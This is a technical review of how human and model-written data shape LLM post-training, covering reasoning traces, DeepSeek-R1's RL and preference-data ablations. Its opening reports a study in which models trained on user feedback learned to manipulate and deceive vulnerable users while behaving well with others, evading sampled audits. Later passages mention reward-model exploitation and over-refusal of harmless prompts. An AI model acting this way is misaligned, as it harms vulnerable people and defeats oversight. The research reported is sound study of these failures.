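The GPT-4o update flattered users in general, but a model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

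A model can learn to manipulate only vulnerable users because its answers depend on what each user writes. If users' messages reveal that they are vulnerable, manipulating them raises the reward without lowering it for other users. This would also be hard to detect. A random sample of 50 conversations with different users has a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable 2%. Average ratings would barely change either, since raising approval among those users from 50% to 100% adds only one percentage point to the overall rate.

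Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and using AI judges to filter out problematic answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does so in real products. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o contains no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people.

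### What users know and annotators don't

Users know what they meant by a prompt, but annotators have to guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have guessed wrong because they couldn't see where customers would use the answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that models can't supply information about what users meant on their own either.

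Users also want a wider range of things than a small team of annotators is likely to think of. Jin and colleagues summarized the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. Half preferred long, informative answers and 36% short ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers for beginners. A model trained on data from 1,268 users was also better than one trained on a similar amount of data from 10 users.

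Users are less reliable judges of whether an answer is true, because they often ask about things they don't know. Jin and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a simulated user points out the faulty step in a solution to a math problem, and the model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the simulated users knew where the mistakes were because annotators had already checked each step. A real student who asks a chatbot for help with the same problem may give a wrong solution a thumbs-up.

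## Should a model learn to reason from people's worked solutions or from model-written ones?

Developers can teach a model to reason by training it on worked solutions, which are demonstrations that contain a chain of thought (the written steps of reasoning that lead to an answer). Models often learn more from solutions written by other models than from those written by people, even though people have written a great many and most are correct. This is sometimes true even when the model-written solutions end in a wrong answer.

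### Why a correct solution can be a poor lesson

People write solutions for readers who can fill in the gaps. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, give an example from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The task is to find the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution puts the numbers straight into the distance formula, then adds that 8 and 15 belong to a Pythagorean triple, so the answer must be 17. GPT-4's solution states the formula first and simplifies it one line at a time. On the algebra problems in MATH, human solutions averaged 162 tokens, while GPT-4's averaged 327.

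When a solution skips a step, the next token is hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right number a probability of 0.01 when it has to produce it at once. That token adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6, to the loss. If ten intermediate tokens with a probability of 0.9 each lead to the same number, they add about 1.05 in total. SFT on the solution that skips these steps pushes the model to guess a result it can't yet derive, while SFT on the full solution trains it on steps it can almost take already.

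Human solutions also leave out false starts, and they often present steps in a different order from the one in which they were discovered. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually solve a problem first and write it up afterwards, so conclusions can come before the steps that support them. A model might work out that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that the third matches, and then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. If it learns from write-ups that state the conclusion first, it may learn to state conclusions before it has grounds for them.

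### Early work on model-written solutions

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a model attempts problems with known answers, trains on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and repeats the process. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. ReST-EM, from 2023, used a similar loop of sampling, filtering and training with larger models, and its developers reported better results in mathematics and coding than from fine-tuning on human solutions alone.

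For OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, also from 2023, annotators marked about 800,000 individual steps in model-written solutions as right or wrong, rather than writing solutions themselves. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

Ren and colleagues compared human-written and model-written solutions for the same problems, which the earlier studies of chat answers had not done. They fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B that were already trained as assistants, using 1,000 solutions in each run. The table shows Mistral's accuracy after training on algebra problems. Mistral was never trained on the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

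| Who wrote the algebra solutions | Algebra | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.5% | 41.3% |
| People | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4 | 30.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 55.4% |

Training on the human solutions raised the model's algebra score by only two points and cut its GSM8K accuracy by more than a third. Llama 2 didn't show the same pattern. Training it on GPT-4's algebra solutions instead of people's raised its algebra score by only 2.4 points and slightly lowered its GSM8K score.

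Ren and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's solutions worked better because they were more detailed. They had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step, to an average of 484 tokens. Mistral scored 22.3% after training on these, well below the 30.2% it reached with GPT-4's own, shorter solutions. The researchers think that familiarity, their term for how close a solution is to the model's own distribution, matters too. Human solutions had much higher perplexity than model-written ones under both student models. The researchers then had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions and sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the more familiar versions (perplexity 2.10) and 23.1% after training on the less familiar ones (4.66). The less familiar versions may have done worse simply because they were awkwardly written. Both student models had also already learned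 to write like assistants, so it isn't surprising that another assistant's prose had low perplexity under them.

### Wrong answers that taught more than human solutions

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second problem by using base models. Gemma-2-27B-IT, an assistant from Google, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. When some ended in the right answer and others in a wrong one, the study randomly chose one of each. It trained smaller models separately on the right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, then compared the results with training on human solutions and, in some cases, on human solutions that Gemma had reworded. MBPP consists of short Python problems. Countdown asks for an equation that reaches a target from three or four given numbers, and it has no human solutions.

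| Test | Student model | Human | Right answers | Wrong answers | Reworded human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 22 | 23 | |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 52 | 53 | |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 38 | 40 | |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 58 | 59 | |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
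| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | | 36 | 16 | |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B | | 38 | 21 | |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | | 34 | 18 | |

Model-written solutions with wrong answers did better than human solutions wherever the table has both, except for Qwen on MATH, which already scored 53% without training. When the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on MATH with five random seeds, it averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 22.3% with model-written solutions that had right answers and 18.3% with those that had wrong answers, with standard deviations below one point.

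These figures slightly overstate how well training on wrong answers worked. Each is the best score that any saved version of the model reached on the test itself, which favors erratic training runs. Averaged over all saved versions, Llama's MATH score was 15% with wrong answers and 17% with human solutions, the reverse of the order in the table. The human baseline is also low. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH without further training when its prompt contained four worked examples, so training on 7,500 human solutions did no better than putting four examples in the prompt.

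A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain good reasoning. In one GSM8K example, 24 kilos of sugar are split among four bags, and one bag tears and loses half its sugar. The model correctly finds that the torn bag has 3 kilos left, but then counts 3 kilos instead of 6 for each of the other bags. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions to MATH problems and judged that six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with right answers, they judged that four had seriously flawed reasoning. One of those four counted the same course combinations twice and reached the correct total by luck. Sorting solutions by their final answers therefore only roughly separates good reasoning from bad.

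Correctness matters more in Countdown, because an almost correct equation misses the target. Training on right answers roughly doubled the score compared with training on wrong ones. Even so, all three models did better after training on wrong answers than with four examples in the prompt, perhaps because they learned how to lay out a search.

To see how much bad reasoning a model tolerates, the researchers asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for thoroughly flawed solutions. In one of them, it multiplies a ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these into the set with right answers and trained Gemma-2-2B:

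| Share of flawed solutions | MATH accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |

Chandra and colleagues describe the model as tolerant of up to 25% flawed solutions because, at that level, it still matched a model trained on human-written solutions. But it had lost five of the six points that model-written solutions gained over human-written ones. When trained only on flawed solutions, it scored below the untrained base model's 12%.

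### How much does closeness explain?

The table of flawed solutions only partly supports the closeness explanation. Human solutions started with a much higher loss than anything Gemma wrote, and training on them did worse than training on Gemma's correct solutions. But nonsense solutions from the same teacher were nearly as close to the student's distribution as correct ones, and the results differed by 15 points. The student's own solutions are also evidence against closeness as the main cause. They should be closer to its distribution than the larger model's, but Gemma-2-2B reached 19% after training on its own solutions with right answers and 15% on those with wrong answers, both lower than with human solutions. However, the set with right answers was small because the student had solved only 1,295 of the training problems.

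Rewording is the more direct test because it is meant to change the phrasing but keep the reasoning. It raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH score by three points and Gemma-2-9B's by seven. But the perplexity of the human solutions fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 0.03 in average loss per token. In Ren and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, the loss changed by about 0.8 per token and accuracy by seven points. If the solutions' closeness to what the model would write were the only cause in both studies, the same change in loss would have had about ten times as much effect on accuracy in the Gemma-2-2B experiment. The models differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that rewording changed something else that mattered.

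Format is one possible explanation. In the paper's published example, the reworded solution ends with the "Final Answer" line that the test prompt asks for, while the human solution does not. The rewriter might also have made a few missing steps explicit, although the researchers found the versions very similar when they checked by hand. Length and detail also complicate the main comparison, since GPT-4's algebra solutions were twice as long as people's in Ren and colleagues' data. The largest student model had 9 billion parameters, and a stronger model might fill the gaps in a human solution more easily.

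In their own rewording experiment, Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite the human solutions it would then be trained on, so no stronger model could introduce better reasoning. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 43.4% with the originals to 51.0% with the rewritten versions, even though the researchers had discarded the quarter of the rewrites that ended in a wrong answer. On algebra, Mistral rewrote only 24% of the solutions correctly. Training on those gave 19.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for the originals of the same problems. The gains are modest, but they are the best evidence here that phrasing matters apart from the writer's skill. They also suggest having experts make sure the solutions are correct and the student model reword them.

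### DeepSeek-R1 and learning without demonstrations

Reinforcement learning (RL) can avoid the question of whose solutions to copy, because the model learns from its own attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that human reasoning traces are slow to collect and introduce cognitive biases, and that a model trained to replicate them can't reason better than the people who wrote them. They therefore trained their base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, with RL and no SFT, and called the result R1-Zero.

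For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned a reward for being correct, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

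On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although this training included no demonstrations of how to do so. It had still seen human reasoning in pretraining. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that human reasoning traces hold a model back, but R1-Zero's success shows only that a model can do without them in post-training. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, says it is premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside DeepSeek's models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

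R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used human input again for the released model, R1. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of readable, conversational reasoning, including model outputs that annotators had cleaned up. It then trained the model with RL on reasoning tasks, followed by SFT on a broader mixture and more RL that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

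| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After cold-start examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After broader SFT | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the low AIME score after the cold start to the small number of examples. The model also hadn't been through RL at that stage, so its 59.0% doesn't show that readable reasoning is worse. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own version of the report, gives better evidence that readability may lower performance. In an ablation, a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

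People did less in the rest of the process than they did for InstructGPT. DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of answers for the helpfulness reward model. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because models tend to find ways to exploit one during long training.

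DeepSeek then distilled R1's reasoning into smaller Qwen and Llama models by fine-tuning them on a data mixture that included R1's worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, puts the full SFT mixture at about 800,000 samples. The fine-tuned models reasoned better than the original assistant versions of the same models. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT on such ready-made traces as a practical way to give smaller models strong reasoning without RL.

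### Long solutions from experts and from a reasoning model

Two projects from early 2025 showed that a strong base model needs few reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues built s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with traces. According to Du and colleagues, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Ye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in LIMO, using a set of about the same size. Both results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, but people's contribution to the s1 data was mainly selecting the questions. The traces came from Google's Gemini and, in a later version, from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025).

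Du and colleagues asked whether experts could write equally good traces. They recruited former competitors in mathematics, now students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 problems and record their thinking in great detail. The volunteers revised their solutions three times. The second version marked phases of the reasoning, including "But wait..." for a mistake or obstacle. The third added simple special cases, and the fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them. For comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen model trained to reason at length before answering, attempted each problem 512 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution of similar length for each.

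They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem. The last column gives the share of problems for which the most common answer was correct.

| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Experts, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
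| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary assistant's solutions | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| QwQ, right answers | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ, wrong answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% | 33.6% |

Qwen2.5-Math, a 72-billion-parameter model used for comparison without further training, averaged 11.7%. Training on twenty QwQ solutions was enough to exceed that score, but training on any of the four versions of the experts' solutions didn't come close, and three rounds of revision brought no improvement.

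The majority scores show that training on the experts' solutions left the model inconsistent rather than incapable of solving the problems. A majority vote across its attempts found the right answer about 15% of the time, but any single attempt usually failed. Du and colleagues suspect that the solutions gave the model no stable pattern to copy because several people wrote them in different styles. Having a model edit the solutions made the style more uniform and doubled the average accuracy, though it also cut the length by more than half. The similarity between QwQ and the student, which belong to the same model family, would explain the result just as well. The researchers could also choose from 512 model attempts per problem, compared with one expert solution. The study used only fifty problems, and Du and colleagues still expect that carefully curated human reasoning could work.

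The experiment rules out some simple explanations. Removing QwQ's ten most common reasoning phrases, such as "but wait", left average accuracy at 18.7%, so a lack of such phrases doesn't explain why the experts' solutions failed. When the researchers had an ordinary assistant add self-checks to its own solutions, the model trained on them didn't improve. Using harder or more varied problems also made little difference, but traces of about 6,000 tokens raised accuracy to 23.3%.

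Dacheng Li, Shiyi Cao and colleagues had reached a similar view in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 long solutions and tested the effect of damaging the solutions in different ways. Wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2%, and removing reasoning keywords did little harm, but shuffling or deleting steps did a lot of harm. They concluded that structure matters more than content. Chandra and colleagues' lemon arithmetic limits that conclusion. A failed but honest attempt still contains mostly sound steps in a sensible order, but a solution with invented formulas throughout can look just as orderly and teach the model to reason badly.

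Long traces don't help every student model. When Du and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, neither did better than the untrained comparison model. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's long traces often repeated itself, which accounted for over 60% of its wrong responses.

### What people still supply

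Even the methods that avoid human solutions depend on human problems and answers. MATH and GSM8K are human-written, and Du and colleagues took their 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics. STaR needs an answer key to decide which attempts to keep, and Chandra and colleagues needed one to sort theirs. Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation, but someone still has to write the questions and make the verifier reliable.

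Using an answer key to filter model-written solutions works less well when the model can guess the answer. On ECQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Mistral scored 68.0% after training on human explanations and 58.6% after training on its own explanations that had led to the right choice. Ren and colleagues read Mistral's explanations and found that the reasoning in many of them was unsound. They had given GPT-4 the correct choices before it wrote its explanations, which worked better than people's.

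A model can also invent reasoning for an answer it has been given. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained on 10,000 conversations to write the missing reasoning for a finished answer in the style of its own model family. An AI judge gave its traces an average probability of 0.54 of having come from that family, compared with 0.66 for genuine traces. This score measures how authentic the reasoning seems, not whether it is correct. The same approach could turn an expert's bare answer into a worked solution in the model family's style, but a person or a program would still have to check the steps.

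Models trained on valid steps still need such checks. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on valid solutions to grade-school problems. On problems as hard as those in training, right answers and valid reasoning nearly always occurred together. On harder problems, the models increasingly gave right answers with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic, and the researchers caught them only by comparing them with how the quantities in the problem depend on one another.

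That comparison is possible because grade-school problems have a known structure. The structure of a treatment plan or a legal argument is harder for a program to check, and there is often no single right answer. For such tasks, people supply grading criteria, such as the rubrics that doctors wrote for HealthBench, and a model's reasoning can improve only as far as those criteria distinguish sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

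## What do open post-training reports show when human data is added, removed or replaced?

Most of the experiments covered so far tested one question, often on a small model. Developers' reports on open models describe whole training recipes, and their evidence about human data varies in strength. Controlled ablations provide the strongest evidence. Comparisons between an older and a newer version are weaker because several things have usually changed between them. Many other claims are developers' statements about what worked, without published figures.

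### Meta's shift from demonstrations to comparisons

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) is several model generations old, but few companies have described such a large annotation project in as much detail. Meta began SFT with public instruction data, then set aside millions of examples from outside sources and used a smaller set that annotators had written for it through vendors. It stopped collecting them at 27,540 and says that its results "notably improved", but gives no scores. The number of examples, their source, their quality and their resemblance to dialogue all changed at once, so the report doesn't show which change caused any improvement.

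The developers also say that data from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different model performance. They give no figures for this either and don't say whether the vendors differed in their screening, their instructions or the prompts their annotators wrote.

The developers compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the SFT model and found that the model's were often as good, so they shifted the remaining annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. They did the same for safety after a few thousand demonstrations, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Once a model writes as well as its annotators, training it on their answers improves it little, but it can still improve from their judgments about which of its own answers is better.

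Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons for Meta. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows how often the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on new helpfulness pairs, and how often the safety model agreed with them on new safety pairs.

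| Annotator's judgment of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

An overall accuracy of 63% or 64% sounds poor, but it depends heavily on how many close pairs the test contains. The developers also used these grades in training, by subtracting a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores:

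$$L = -\log \sigma(r_A - r_B - m).$$

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training keeps widening the gap. Meta used large margins for clear preferences and small ones for slight preferences, and found that this could make the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs where one answer was clearly better.

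Reward-model accuracy rose as Meta collected more weekly batches of comparisons, and it had not leveled off when all the data was used. The rise reflects both more data and more recent data, because each new batch contained answers from the latest chat models and the test set pooled examples from all the batches. A reward model trained only on early batches had therefore never seen answers like those in much of the test set.

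The developers discarded outside demonstrations for SFT but kept about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets for reward modeling. They reported seeing no sign that these comparisons made the reward models worse. One possible reason for the difference is that SFT trains a model to reproduce the style of every example, while a reward model can learn what people prefer from answers that no one would want the assistant to copy.

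In its best-controlled experiment, Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed flat.

Models trained with more safety data also refused more harmless requests, which the flat average did not show. These refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The safety and helpfulness scores came from Meta's own reward models. Those models were trained on the judgments of annotators who followed the same guidelines, so the scores might not reflect faults that those annotators overlooked.

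### Changing the preference data or the algorithm

By 2024, models were writing much of the kind of material that annotators had written for Llama 2. For Llama 3, Meta still collected human preferences, but it used a reward model trained on them to choose among model-written answers, which then served as demonstrations. NVIDIA relied on models even more. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a pipeline that uses them to generate training data, with people labeling only a small part of the data, including HelpSteer2. These results show that a capable assistant can be trained with little human writing, but without versions trained on more human data for comparison, it is unclear whether the substitution made the models better or worse.

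Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared sources of preference data more directly. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT, trained a separate copy with DPO on each of 14 datasets, and tested the copies on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows nine of the 14 datasets.

| Preference data | Who judged | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
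|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | | | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Users | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Users | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Annotators | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, AI labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH | Annotators | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
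| Nectar | AI judge | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings averaged | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

None of the six datasets with human judgments raised the average by more than 1.3 points, while the better version of UltraFeedback raised it by 4.2. The Arena datasets did worst, mainly because their safety scores fell. On the other five categories, the 2023 Arena data raised the starting model's average from 49.8 to 52.2, while HH raised it to 51.1. Movva and colleagues found that Arena's users strongly disliked refusals, which may explain much of the safety loss.

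These comparisons use the same starting model and algorithm, but the datasets differ in size, prompts and answers as well as in who judged them. The two AlpacaFarm rows come from one project and differ by only 0.7 points, and the set with GPT-4's labels has twice as many pairs. GPT-4 is also the judge in AlpacaEval, which is part of the instruction-following category, so training on its preferences may raise a model's score there without making the model better at following instructions. UltraFeedback's advantage extends beyond AlpacaEval, since its better version also raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3.

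The two UltraFeedback rows are closer to a controlled ablation. One version chooses the better answer by a single overall score, and the other by the average of separate ratings of several qualities. This change in how scores became labels made a difference of 0.7 points.

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether UltraFeedback works well because strong models wrote its answers. They built three sets of 10,000 answer pairs, drawn from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the dataset. Training on these sets produced average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. GPT-4's preference labels therefore seem to have mattered more than the quality of the answers. Even a weak model's answers can be useful in preference training if the judge can identify the better one.

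The researchers trained models with both DPO and PPO on the same five datasets. They cut Stack Exchange, HH and Nectar to 60,908 pairs each to match UltraFeedback, and left the smaller 2023 Arena set whole. PPO did better on every dataset, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. With DPO alone, the average scores for the best and worst datasets differed by 6.3 points, or 4.3 without Arena. Both gaps were much larger than even PPO's largest gain, which is a slightly fairer comparison than its average gain because the gaps are between the best and worst datasets.

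Models trained on the smaller versions of the datasets scored slightly lower. Cutting Stack Exchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the DPO average from 57.8 to 56.7. Removing two-thirds of Nectar's pairs lowered the average from 59.2 to 58.4, and shrinking HH lowered it from 58.1 to 57.8. At equal size, UltraFeedback led Nectar by 2.6 points and HH by 3.2, so its advantage over them doesn't come from having more data.

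Ivison and colleagues found a much weaker connection between a reward model's accuracy and the assistant's performance than Meta had. Meta had argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model can be "directly translated into an improvement" in the assistant. Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another of the same size on a mixture of 259,851 pairs, which added HH, HelpSteer, human-marked math solutions, Nectar and Stack Exchange. The mixture raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8. After PPO, the assistant trained with the mixture's reward model averaged 61.6, and the one trained with the UltraFeedback reward model averaged 62.2.

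Using UltraFeedback prompts for PPO favored the reward model trained only on that dataset. Even so, a gain of almost 19 points in reward model accuracy did not improve the assistant overall. Meta's rising accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that its later comparisons improved Llama 2's chat models.

### Removing one source at a time from Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report the most informative ablations of demonstrations in *Tülu 3*. After choosing a mixture for SFT, they removed one part at a time and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. One part, WildChat, provided prompts from real users. For another, the persona data, they had GPT-4o invent tasks from the viewpoint of a described person, such as a machine-learning researcher, and had models answer them. The average covers 12 test scores.

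| SFT data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 46.8 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 45.2 | 95.2 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 48.9 | 93.9 |
| Without math data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 47.1 | 93.5 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 45.5 | 74.7 |

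Removing WildChat lowered the average by 1.2 points and cut the AlpacaEval score by 40%. The other 11 scores fell by 0.9 points on average, with losses on reasoning and reading tests that have little to do with chat. Only the competition-math and safety scores rose.

Lambert and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse real-world data is valuable. The ablation supports the value of WildChat as a whole, but it doesn't isolate what the users contributed. The developers had kept only conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the answers, so removing WildChat removed both the users' prompts and GPT-4's answers, and left a smaller training set.

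Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points, a larger effect than WildChat had on any test. IFEval measures whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the developers had generated 29,980 persona examples covering the 25 types of constraint in that test. Model-written prompts can apparently teach a narrow skill well when the developer knows what the test will cover. Users' prompts improved a wider range of scores by smaller amounts, perhaps because nobody had designed them for a particular test.

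The developers repeated the training with different random seeds, which few reports do. Five runs of the full mixture had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. The 60.1 in the table matches the best of these, so WildChat's contribution is more fairly measured from the five-run mean of 59.9, which makes it about one point. That is still well above the 0.3-point spread between runs. At 70 billion parameters, three runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so training each version once could not detect an effect as small as WildChat's in a model of that size.

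In another ablation, the Tülu 3 developers trained on samples of different sizes, each with the same proportions as the full mixture. The average score kept rising up to the full set of about a million examples, with a large gain on GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the data grew. Removing the persona data raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.1 points, so some of the decline may come from particular sources. Answers containing facts the base model didn't know could also contribute, as in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, but nobody tested this for Tülu 3.

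The larger sample raised the average score partly because it includes many tests of skills that improve with more training examples. A developer who cared mainly about truthfulness might have chosen a smaller sample.

### Preferences without human judges

Tülu 3's preference data contains no new human judgments. For each prompt, four models wrote answers, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers averaged each answer's four ratings, took the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

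The developers tested five AI judges on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, and trained a model with DPO on each judge's labels.

| Judge | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

The best and worst judges differ by only 0.7 points, and some of that could be chance. A cheap judge was almost as good as an expensive one here. But the judges could share biases, so their similar results don't show that the labels were right. The experiment also included no human judge, so it can't show whether replacing annotators made the assistant worse.

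In the one comparison that included human-labeled data, Lambert and colleagues found that HelpSteer2 gave a lower average score than their best mixture at 8 billion parameters. But HelpSteer2 is far smaller than the mixture and uses different prompts and answers. They also had a legal reason to leave it out: some of its prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users had never agreed to have their conversations used for training.

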